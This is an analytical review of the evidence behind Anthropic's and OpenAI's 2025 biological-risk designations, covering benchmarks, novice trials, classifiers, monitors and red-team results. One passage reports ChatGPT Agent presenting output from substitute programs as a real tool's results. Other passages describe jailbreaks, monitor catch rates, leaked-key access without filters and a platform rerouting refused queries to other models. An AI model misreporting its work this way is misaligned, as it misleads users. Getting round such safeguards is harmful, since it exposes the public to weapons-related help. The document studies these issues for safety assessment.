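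The test also had only 108 questions, so at a score around 40%, the choice of questions alone could shift the result by up to about 9 points either way. OpenAI's published confidence intervals mostly leave this out, since they measure how much a model's answers vary when it attempts the same questions again. OpenAI acknowledges that its intervals can be too narrow on small tests. All the models answered the same questions, so their ranking is more reliable than the finding that they fall a few points short of the median scientist.

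ChatGPT Agent came close to the experts on questions about tacit knowledge but did no better than o3. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions to be obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. They never published the questions, so a model can't have found the answers online. Every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none matched the expert consensus. In August, OpenAI reported that o3 was still the top scorer.

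These results make it harder to explain why o3 was below High. The July system card gives the experts' scores but does not identify any of them as an "indicative threshold", which OpenAI's framework calls for. In August, OpenAI named the 80th-percentile expert's score as the threshold for a new troubleshooting test. By the same standard, every model in the July comparison, including the older ones, would have passed the tacit-knowledge test. That would fit the claim that earlier models were on the cusp, but it would also raise the question of why OpenAI had not acted sooner.

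McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies say which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, when they chose those scores, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism of its decision by doing this for the tests in its system card.

High scores on the virology test are worrying, but they can't show that ChatGPT Agent had just become dangerous in July. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat the human average, and ChatGPT Agent scored no higher than the models before it. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that supplied the questions, later made the test harder by allowing more than one correct choice per question. The models still beat the median expert, who scored 22.1% on the new version.

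OpenAI also tested whether the model reached the Critical threshold, which concerns experts developing new threats. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor, designed scenarios and judged the answers from a version of the model without safeguards. It summarised published work well, but the specialists found no significant uplift in designing new threats that were both feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the exchanges Critical.

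### What outside experts found

The best evidence of a new ability came from SecureBio. Eight members of its AI team worked with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent and concluded that it was roughly as capable as o3 overall, but better at tasks that require finding and combining many sources. In their view, this gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

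SecureBio tested this idea with questions that o3 usually got wrong. It picked ten from World-Class Biology, a very difficult benchmark, that depend mainly on thorough literature searches, where the answer might appear in only one publication. ChatGPT Agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

With only ten questions, o3 would get 4 or more right about one time in 20 by luck alone if it had a 15% chance on each. The questions were also selected because o3 fails them, so a different model of equal overall ability should do better on them. But the other results make luck and selection less convincing explanations. SecureBio also chose 15 hard questions from its Virology Capabilities Test, again because o3 usually failed them, and ChatGPT Agent failed those too. It improved only where searching the literature helped, as SecureBio's explanation predicts.

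ChatGPT Agent scored below o3 on two further sets of questions, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. These scores probably understate what the system could do, because the product seemed to change during testing. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of thought instead of searching and reasoning over many steps.

The team's practical tasks also gave mixed results:

- On a DNA design task that involved writing computer code, ChatGPT Agent scored perfectly in nearly every run.
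- On a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen despite an established control, it succeeded only partly, though it avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
- On a task with a protein-design tool, it failed to install the tool, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's own. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

Two virologists at SecureBio then spent about ten hours questioning the system. They found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. It could also handle background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, whereas earlier models needed the user to break up the work. This may help novices a good deal, since they often don't know which questions to ask or in what order.

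Separately, OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version of the agent for three to five hours each. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They rated it about as good as a subject-matter expert on questions about biology and laboratory procedures. It did worse at operating tools, partly because of incomplete answers and technical faults.

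The seven experts saw substantial potential for uplift, mostly for people who already had some skill. They thought that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, with laboratory experience and judgment, would benefit most, perhaps doing days of research in minutes. An inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skills and the judgment to spot the model's mistakes, which could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who kept trying.

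This evidence is weaker support for the High designation than it first appears, because the High threshold concerns novices. OpenAI's analysis of possible attacks did include a route in which a model helps experts make known weapons, and OpenAI put safeguards against it in place before launch, but that route is separate from the High threshold. The experts' ratings were judgments of how much the model would help other people, and none of these sessions measured how much a novice improved.

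ChatGPT Agent was better than o3 at troubleshooting protocols and at finding and assembling scattered information, but about equal or worse on most other published measures. These results suggest specific improvements rather than a general rise in biological ability, as one would expect from adding a strong research tool to a model of o3's ability. The improvements could still matter a great deal for novices if their main obstacle is finding and organising information, but much less if it is a lack of practical skill.

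### The novice trial

The results of OpenAI's trial with novices seem at first to contradict the High designation. People with ChatGPT Agent did little better than people without it, and slightly worse on one of two quizzes.

The trial had two waves. Experienced testers without backgrounds in biosafety first checked that the method worked. A vendor then recruited contractors trained in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology. Everyone was asked to spend at least a day getting familiar with ChatGPT Agent before taking two 60-minute quizzes, each on creating a different known biological agent. On one quiz they could use search engines and other resources but no language model, and on the other they could use ChatGPT Agent. Each quiz required 10 to 15 long answers, with partial credit for specific and complete ones.

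In the table below, the ± figures are OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals. The ranges for the differences come from combining them.

| | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent | Difference, with 95% range | OpenAI's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz A | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) | 0.95 |
| Quiz B | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) | 0.99 |

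OpenAI measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. It designed the trial to detect a d of 0.6, which it called a large effect, although by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The published margins imply standard deviations of about 23 points on Quiz A and 27 on Quiz B, so a d of 0.6 would be a gain of roughly 14 points on Quiz A and 16 on Quiz B. The observed differences correspond to a d of about 0.26 on Quiz A and −0.03 on Quiz B.

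OpenAI tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6, whereas researchers usually test whether an effect is greater than zero. In the usual test, a high p-value means only that the data are inconclusive. Here, the p-value of 0.95 for Quiz A means that if the true effect were exactly 0.6, only about one such trial in 20 would show a smaller gain than the one observed. For Quiz B, the figure is about one in 100.

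The results therefore count against a large effect, strongly on Quiz B and only just by the usual 5% standard on Quiz A. OpenAI says that the tests were non-significant, "indicating" that there was no large effect, but non-significance alone doesn't show this, because a trial with five people would almost certainly have been non-significant too. The useful evidence is how close the p-values are to 1.

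The p-values also don't rule out an effect of ChatGPT Agent. On Quiz A, the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of 15 points. If the true benefit were modest (d = 0.3, or about 7 or 8 points), a standard test for any difference would miss it about seven times in ten in a trial of this size. OpenAI did state the effect size it had designed the trial to detect, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for such studies.

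A more basic limitation is that the participants used a pre-release version of ChatGPT Agent with its safeguards on. OpenAI says, in its account of another exercise with a pre-release version of the same interface, that the version included the model's safety training and early versions of its monitors. The quizzes asked for the kind of information that OpenAI had trained the model to withhold. OpenAI reported the trial among its safeguard tests and later in the card called it a "novice uplift safeguard test".

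The High threshold, by contrast, concerns what a model can do without safeguards. The scores in the table could have come from a dangerous model with good safeguards or a harmless model with none. The trial is therefore compatible with the High designation, and OpenAI would have hoped to see a small gain if the designation was correct and the safeguards worked.

The safeguards also help explain why the results differed from those of Anthropic's planning trial, in which people using Opus 4 scored 38 points higher than the control group. Anthropic's participants had up to two days and used a model without safeguards, while OpenAI's had an hour per quiz and used a product with safeguards. The tasks and marking schemes also differed, so we can't use the two trials to judge which model was more capable.

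OpenAI's trial would have been much more informative with a third group using a helpful-only ChatGPT Agent. Without that group, the results can't distinguish strong safeguards from a weak model. If the third group had scored far above the other two, the trial would have shown that the model could help novices and that the safeguards were preventing it. If it had scored about the same, that would have been evidence that the model gave novices little help on these quizzes even without safeguards. Even with a third group, the trial would have measured only written knowledge, which *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes from "real uplift", an improvement in what an unskilled person can actually do in a laboratory.

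OpenAI nevertheless relied on the trial to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. It judged the risk that users could gather dangerous information a little at a time, by asking increasingly detailed questions or combining harmless-looking answers from several sessions, to be low, "as demonstrated by" the novices' failure to gain significant uplift. But OpenAI's own analysis says that someone would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months to cause serious harm, and each participant had ChatGPT Agent for a single one-hour quiz. The trial is decent evidence that the protected product did not give novices a lot of quick help, but poor evidence about what a patient user could learn from it.

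## What did the declarations change in practice?

Anyone estimating when AI becomes a biological risk has to separate what a model can do from the help the public can get despite its safeguards. Safeguards may keep the public from getting that help long after a model is able to give it to a novice. If they fail, the public can get it as soon as the model is released.

Before these protections, the difference between the two was small for a determined user. When Anthropic first committed to the ASL-3 standard, universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work on most questions in a field, were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use", according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Training a model to refuse therefore stopped casual users but few others. With the new protections, both companies tried to open a gap between what their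 models could do and what people could get out of them. (A model whose weights anyone can download has no such gap, because its users can strip the safeguards out.)

### Anthropic's filters

The main new protection on Claude Opus 4 was a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that check users' messages and Opus 4's answers, and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, not the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons also included in CBRN-3.

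Slower and more powerful classifiers search conversations afterwards for anything the first set missed. They can't block an answer, but Anthropic learns from them how often its filters fail. The company also pays outsiders who report a universal jailbreak between $1,500 and $26,000, and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

When a new jailbreak appears, Anthropic can generate many variations of it and retrain the classifiers on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack exercises, this retraining cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of harmless questions blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Organisations with a legitimate need for blocked material can apply for an exemption. Anthropic vets them by hand and keeps monitoring how they use it.

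Anthropic interpreted its policy's robustness requirement as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, not stopping every dangerous answer. It expected that a non-expert following one of these paths would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It did not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, and it acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that need only a little help or that take a different route to a weapon from the ones it had studied.

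A lot depends on that assumption about weeks or months. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or at most 36 to 73 days a year. Such intermittent access would badly disrupt a project that needs steady advice, but would do much less to stop someone who needs help only once. Anthropic said it had no confident view on whether a novice could get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out alone. In its own planning trial, Opus 4 improved people's plans within two days, which gives some reason for concern.

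### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, meaning biology that could serve either medicine or an attack. A fast classifier also checked every conversation for anything related to biology, including the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. It passed what it found to a slower reasoning model, which determined whether the user could see the answer. Like Anthropic's classifiers, these two monitors covered biology but not chemistry.

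OpenAI published test results for each layer. In the table, recall is the share of the relevant material that a monitor catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Layer | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Hard prompts written by biosafety experts | Safe answer 87.9% of the time |
| Training to refuse | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | Safe answer 96.9% of the time |
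| First monitor | A sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Second monitor | Deliberately hard cases | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

A rough calculation shows why OpenAI wanted several layers. If the two monitors' errors were independent, together they would catch about 80% of dangerous answers (0.96 × 0.838). The model itself gave an unsafe answer to about 12% of the experts' prompts, so a dangerous answer would reach the user for about 2.4% of those prompts. The true figure could be higher, because prompts that get unsafe answers from the model may also be more likely to get past the monitors, or lower, because OpenAI filled the second monitor's test with borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

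Even a leak of 2.4% would be too much if people could keep trying without consequences, so OpenAI also scans conversations for users who seem to be seeking a biological weapon, has staff and specialists review them, and bans their accounts. In extreme cases it may tell the police. The company rehearsed this on two days of traffic from its own testers. Every active tester reached the queue for human review, and staff banned them all. The result is encouraging, but people who spend two days attacking a system are probably the easiest to spot.

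The monitors' low precision is a problem for legitimate users. About a third of the second monitor's flags on the hard cases were mistakes, which OpenAI said it had accepted in order to catch more dangerous material. As a remedy, in July 2025 it was still building a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking help with weapons.

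### What outside testers found

Both companies invited people to attack their safeguards before launch, and the attackers found weaknesses in both.

Anthropic's largest body of evidence came from a public challenge in which participants tried to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it put into production might be easier to beat, because they were smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests. On a set of attacks from previous testing, the new classifiers blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. Automated tests of this kind mostly measure resistance to known methods.

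Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. The challenge results support this only weakly. Averaged over the eight questions, the successful answers earned about 70% of the marks that a helpful-only model earned, but on one question they earned slightly more than that model. Participants also moved on as soon as they had a passing mark, so they may not have got the best answers they could.

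Before launch, testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks of the newer classifiers. Anthropic said it had effective remedies available for all of them, which does not necessarily mean it had already applied them.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent to 16 experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded the company's internal limit for biological risk. OpenAI said that before launch it fixed each one or decided on review that the content was allowed. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the system for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses. It judged ChatGPT Agent more resistant than other models it had tested in the same way, but warned that the defences relied heavily on one kind of monitoring.

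The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more success breaking the safeguards. Over four rounds, with access to policy documents and monitoring records that ordinary users never see, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven and would send the institute the updated system for more testing. When OpenAI published the system card, the institute had not yet confirmed that the patches worked.

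These results make it very likely that the safeguards increased the time and skill an attacker needed. They are poor evidence of how many weaknesses remained, because a well-informed team kept finding new ones over four rounds.

### The dispute over security

Filters and account bans cannot stop someone who steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere, so both companies also relied on security to prevent theft.

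Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must now use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low limit makes them slow to steal and gives the company longer to notice. If the weights filled one terabyte, copying them out would take under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte a second. At launch Anthropic described these limits as "preliminary" and expected to reach sufficiently low rates only over time.

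The main criticism of Anthropic is that it narrowed its security commitment just before it had to meet it. In the version of its policy that took effect just before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote, which it called a "minor revision". The ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic defines an insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

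That description is hard to accept, because the change left out the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic justifies leaving out state attackers in its policy by saying that a model at this level would not add much to what they can already do. That reasoning also covers an employee working for a foreign government, but not one acting alone, who could sell or publish the weights and so give novices a version without safeguards. In Anthropic's defence, its two-person approval rule does apply to these employees, even though the company did not promise to defend against them.

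OpenAI's security claims were vaguer than Anthropic's. Its system card had two short paragraphs on security, which listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outbound data, monitoring and dedicated security teams, but did not say which attackers these measures were meant to stop. OpenAI said its public account of the safeguards left out details that might help an attacker. That justifies not describing individual controls, but it is a weak reason for leaving out the kinds of attacker, which Anthropic published without obvious harm.

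Neither company published an outside assessment of whether its finished security worked. Anthropic went further than OpenAI on outside review. Auditors had examined an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and the company held several general security certifications that require audits and promised continuing outside reviews. But it did not publish the auditors' findings, and it admitted that it was still reducing the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

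In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objected that Anthropic was still protecting newer, much more capable models at the ASL-3 level, which does not aim to stop state attackers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thezvi urged it to do so next time.

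### The contractor gap

In the most serious known failure of these protections, Anthropic left its biological classifiers switched off for one large group of users. The company disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in a risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes in detail.

Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. The classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so none of these conversations reached the systems that would normally review them.

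Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors had no screening capable of stopping "even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the company's 2026 name for the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got hired. The models' training to refuse was presumably still in place, but Anthropic had added the classifiers because that training was not enough to guard against novices.

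After finding the gap, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written. The Next Web gives the results:

- The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
- Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them.
- Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which contractors were deliberately trying to get harmful answers.
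- Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the exercise transcripts chosen at random.

They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had harmless or harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The conclusion is plausible, but the check was weakest for the exercises, where a malicious contractor would have been hardest to recognise. Participants were hired to seek harmful answers, so a malicious one would have looked like the rest, and staff read only 30 of about 378 transcripts from the exercises. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to about 35 of the others could still be concerning at the usual 95% confidence level. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 to identify dangerous conversations.

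Because of the gap, Anthropic now says it should have rated the biological risk from its models as low in February 2026, rather than very low. It said the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the discovery made other unknown failures of the same kind more likely. thezvi thought Anthropic was right to worry about this, and was struck by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. Anthropic also raised its separate rating for misalignment, the risk of models acting against their makers' intentions, from very low to low, but for different reasons.

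A smaller failure involved the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic found that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic regarded a classifier failure that let harmful answers through as worse than a public jailbreak, and wrote that it expected "such events to be rare". The contractor gap began when the protections launched and lasted eleven months, during which the new filters applied to most of the public but not to tens of thousands of people. The ASL-3 announcement is therefore a reliable guide to when Anthropic introduced its classifiers, but not to whose use they covered.

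### What monitoring has caught

In September 2026 the company published case studies of people who had tried to misuse its models, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Five of them concern biology:

| Who | What they wanted | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists served by an unauthorised platform | A grant application for work that could make a virus more harmful | Blocked the requests |
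| A researcher in a region Anthropic does not serve | Weeks of help planning experiments on an animal virus | Blocked the work on stronger models, but not on the weakest |
| A customer of an unauthorised reseller | A complete grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system | Let it through, since the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A system for designing molecules based on venoms, with medical aims | Mostly let it through |
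| A researcher in a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins, with progress reports kept deliberately vague | Mostly let it through |

All five cases involve working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it describes no resulting harm. It banned the accounts because users had evaded its regional restrictions or hidden the purpose of their work, and because the research could have helped a weapons programme as well as medicine.

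The cases therefore provide little evidence about the danger behind the 2025 declarations, which was that a novice might make a known weapon. Anthropic explains that it designed its classifiers to prevent this and to let the venom and toxin work through. None of the five cases involved a novice, but Anthropic chose cases that were notable and new, so it could have left out a novice whom the classifiers stopped at the first question.

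Where the classifiers applied, they seem to have worked fairly well. The researcher studying the animal virus exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with two weaker models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which was released under ASL-2. Anthropic estimated that these models gave mostly clerical help, such as organising data and discussing study designs, and much less help than a stronger model could have given.

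Account bans worked less well. Anthropic shut down the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results. A determined user blocked by one company's filter can switch to another company's model, so the filter's effect on overall risk depends partly on what competitors allow.

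Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. From all this, the company concluded that classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intentions in advanced biology, and that the most powerful biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

Less evidence is available about OpenAI. Its ChatGPT Agent system card describes how the company would detect and ban such users, but it was published on launch day, so it could not include any real cases. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no other company had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its own platform to develop biological weapons.

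## Do the tests and later trials show that novices gain real ability?

A high test score is a long way from a weapon. To make one, a novice would have to know the relevant biology, turn that knowledge into a workable plan, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and keep going through repeated failures. The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran in 2025 mostly covered knowledge and planning:

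| Step | What the companies' 2025 tests covered |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Many sets of questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test |
| Planning | Anthropic's two-day planning trial and long virology tasks; OpenAI's one-hour quizzes |
| Materials | Written and simulated exercises only |
| Hands-on skill | Questions about laboratory know-how, but no laboratory work |
| Persistence | Almost nothing, since the longest human trial lasted two days |

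Anthropic acknowledged in September 2025 that written trials leave out access to materials, persistence and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye when a reaction is ready.

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the chances of completing each. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of writing a workable plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, which gives a 1% chance of doing both. A model that raises the chance of a workable plan to 60%, without changing the chance of carrying it out, triples the overall chance to 3%. Help with planning can therefore matter even if a model teaches no laboratory skill, although the overall chance stays small if the laboratory step is hard enough.

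### The Virology Capabilities Test

Among the published question sets, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closest to practical work. Virologists wrote and reviewed its troubleshooting questions, which are meant to be practically relevant and have no answers online. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions in the full version need images. The report gives a newer model's results on the rest. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to misuse rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

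Each question in this format lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects exactly the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

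AI models passed that mark early. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists in early 2025, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.) Claude went from below the expert average to comfortably above it within a year. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, up from 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the test results in Mythos Preview's system card.

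The expert average helped to rule out danger while models scored below it. Once every leading model scores above it, a pass provides almost no information about whether a model is dangerous. If 95% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones beat the expert average, learning that a new model has done so doesn't change the odds that it is dangerous. The VCT can still rank models, since even a score of 57.4% leaves room for improvement, but nobody knows which score, if any, would show that a novice could succeed with a model's help. Anthropic was still using the VCT in June 2026 as one of its tests for CB-1.

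### Epoch AI's assessment of the companies' tests

Ho and Berg compared the published biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and found that companies relied heavily on question sets with automatic marking. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

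The most common question sets were the VCT, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg thought the VCT was by far the most informative. They found many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy closer to a science quiz than to real work. They also doubted the value of LAB-Bench's questions about faulty procedures, since an attacker could look up the correct versions. Models scored close to perfect on most public question sets, but not on the VCT.

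The companies' private tests might have filled the gap, but outsiders could learn little from them because the companies often did not report how they ran and scored the tests. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy prevents misuse, but they doubted that this explained all the omissions, since companies also left out harmless details such as the range of possible scores. Outsiders also rarely saw how one company's model did on another's tests, so they could not say, for example, how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

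Critics mainly objected that the tests barely covered the physical obstacles that sceptics consider decisive. Virologists point out that making a synthetic virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Many people already have access to one, but most of them are not novices. Their access is therefore a stronger reason to worry about skilled attackers than about novices, who are the concern behind CBRN-3 and High.

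This criticism seems right about the 2025 tests, but it does not show that the risk was low, nor did Ho and Berg claim that. They thought only physical trials could settle much of the question, and warned that even those could be misleading. A trial that supplies a laboratory might overstate what novices can do, while a short one with unmotivated participants might understate it.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

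Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States wrote in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge, and that people usually acquire skill through years of practice. Ho and Berg quote another sceptic, Norwood, who accepts that AI could help with design but calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point". If they are right, a novice could have help from a model that answers every VCT question correctly and still be unable to do the laboratory work.

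Brent and McKelvey (2025), however, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can do difficult practical work. But it involved chemistry, not living organisms, and we can't infer from one success how many people tried and failed.

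More usefully, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate the skills that the phrase “tacit knowledge” covers. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to follow a whole procedure correctly, or recognise common failures, in weeks to months. They put adapting a procedure to new conditions at months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented at years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but do not accept that ordinary laboratory skill is one. As evidence, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students, including high-schoolers, who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems.

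The dispute therefore depends largely on which skills the easiest dangerous route requires. Jia and colleagues say it requires only foundational ones. Outsiders will struggle to check this, because a full demonstration would amount to a guide to making a weapon. If they are right, AI is more worrying even if it teaches no manual skill, because the remaining obstacles would be knowledge and planning, where models help most.

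Before 2026, there was very little laboratory evidence on this question. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that tacit knowledge might matter less than people think. However, the procedures were easy, and it is hard for a trial to detect a benefit from AI when most people succeed without it.

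The Los Alamos researchers ran a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 completed a three-day procedure on their first attempt, against one of the five with only the internet. With four successes among ten people, chance alone would give the AI group at least three of them about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. (The results for second attempts don't add up. The text says that one more person in the internet group succeeded, which would make two, but gives a total of three.)

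### The laboratory trial of novices

The best evidence comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Anthropic co-sponsored the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

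The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, with their safety classifiers off. Everyone worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, with a full set of equipment but no protocols or teaching. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

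Participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
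|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (preliminary) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (additional) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 people)** | **6.6% (5 people)** |

On the main measure, the AI group did slightly worse. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

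The interval is so wide because the result depended on very few people. About 14 people in the AI group and 9 in the internet group produced the virus, but only 4 and 5 of them, respectively, also completed the DNA task. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a rise to 40%, but its result is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

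The other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group's clearest advantage was in growing cells, where it had a higher success rate and succeeded about six days sooner. The p-value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, in a test that looked only for a benefit. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double that value. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5% of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but the comparison excludes people who dropped out, and they may have differed between the groups.

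Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less trust than one specified in advance.

The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that made up the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. But it suggests that the models helped people start the tasks and get further, even when they did not finish.

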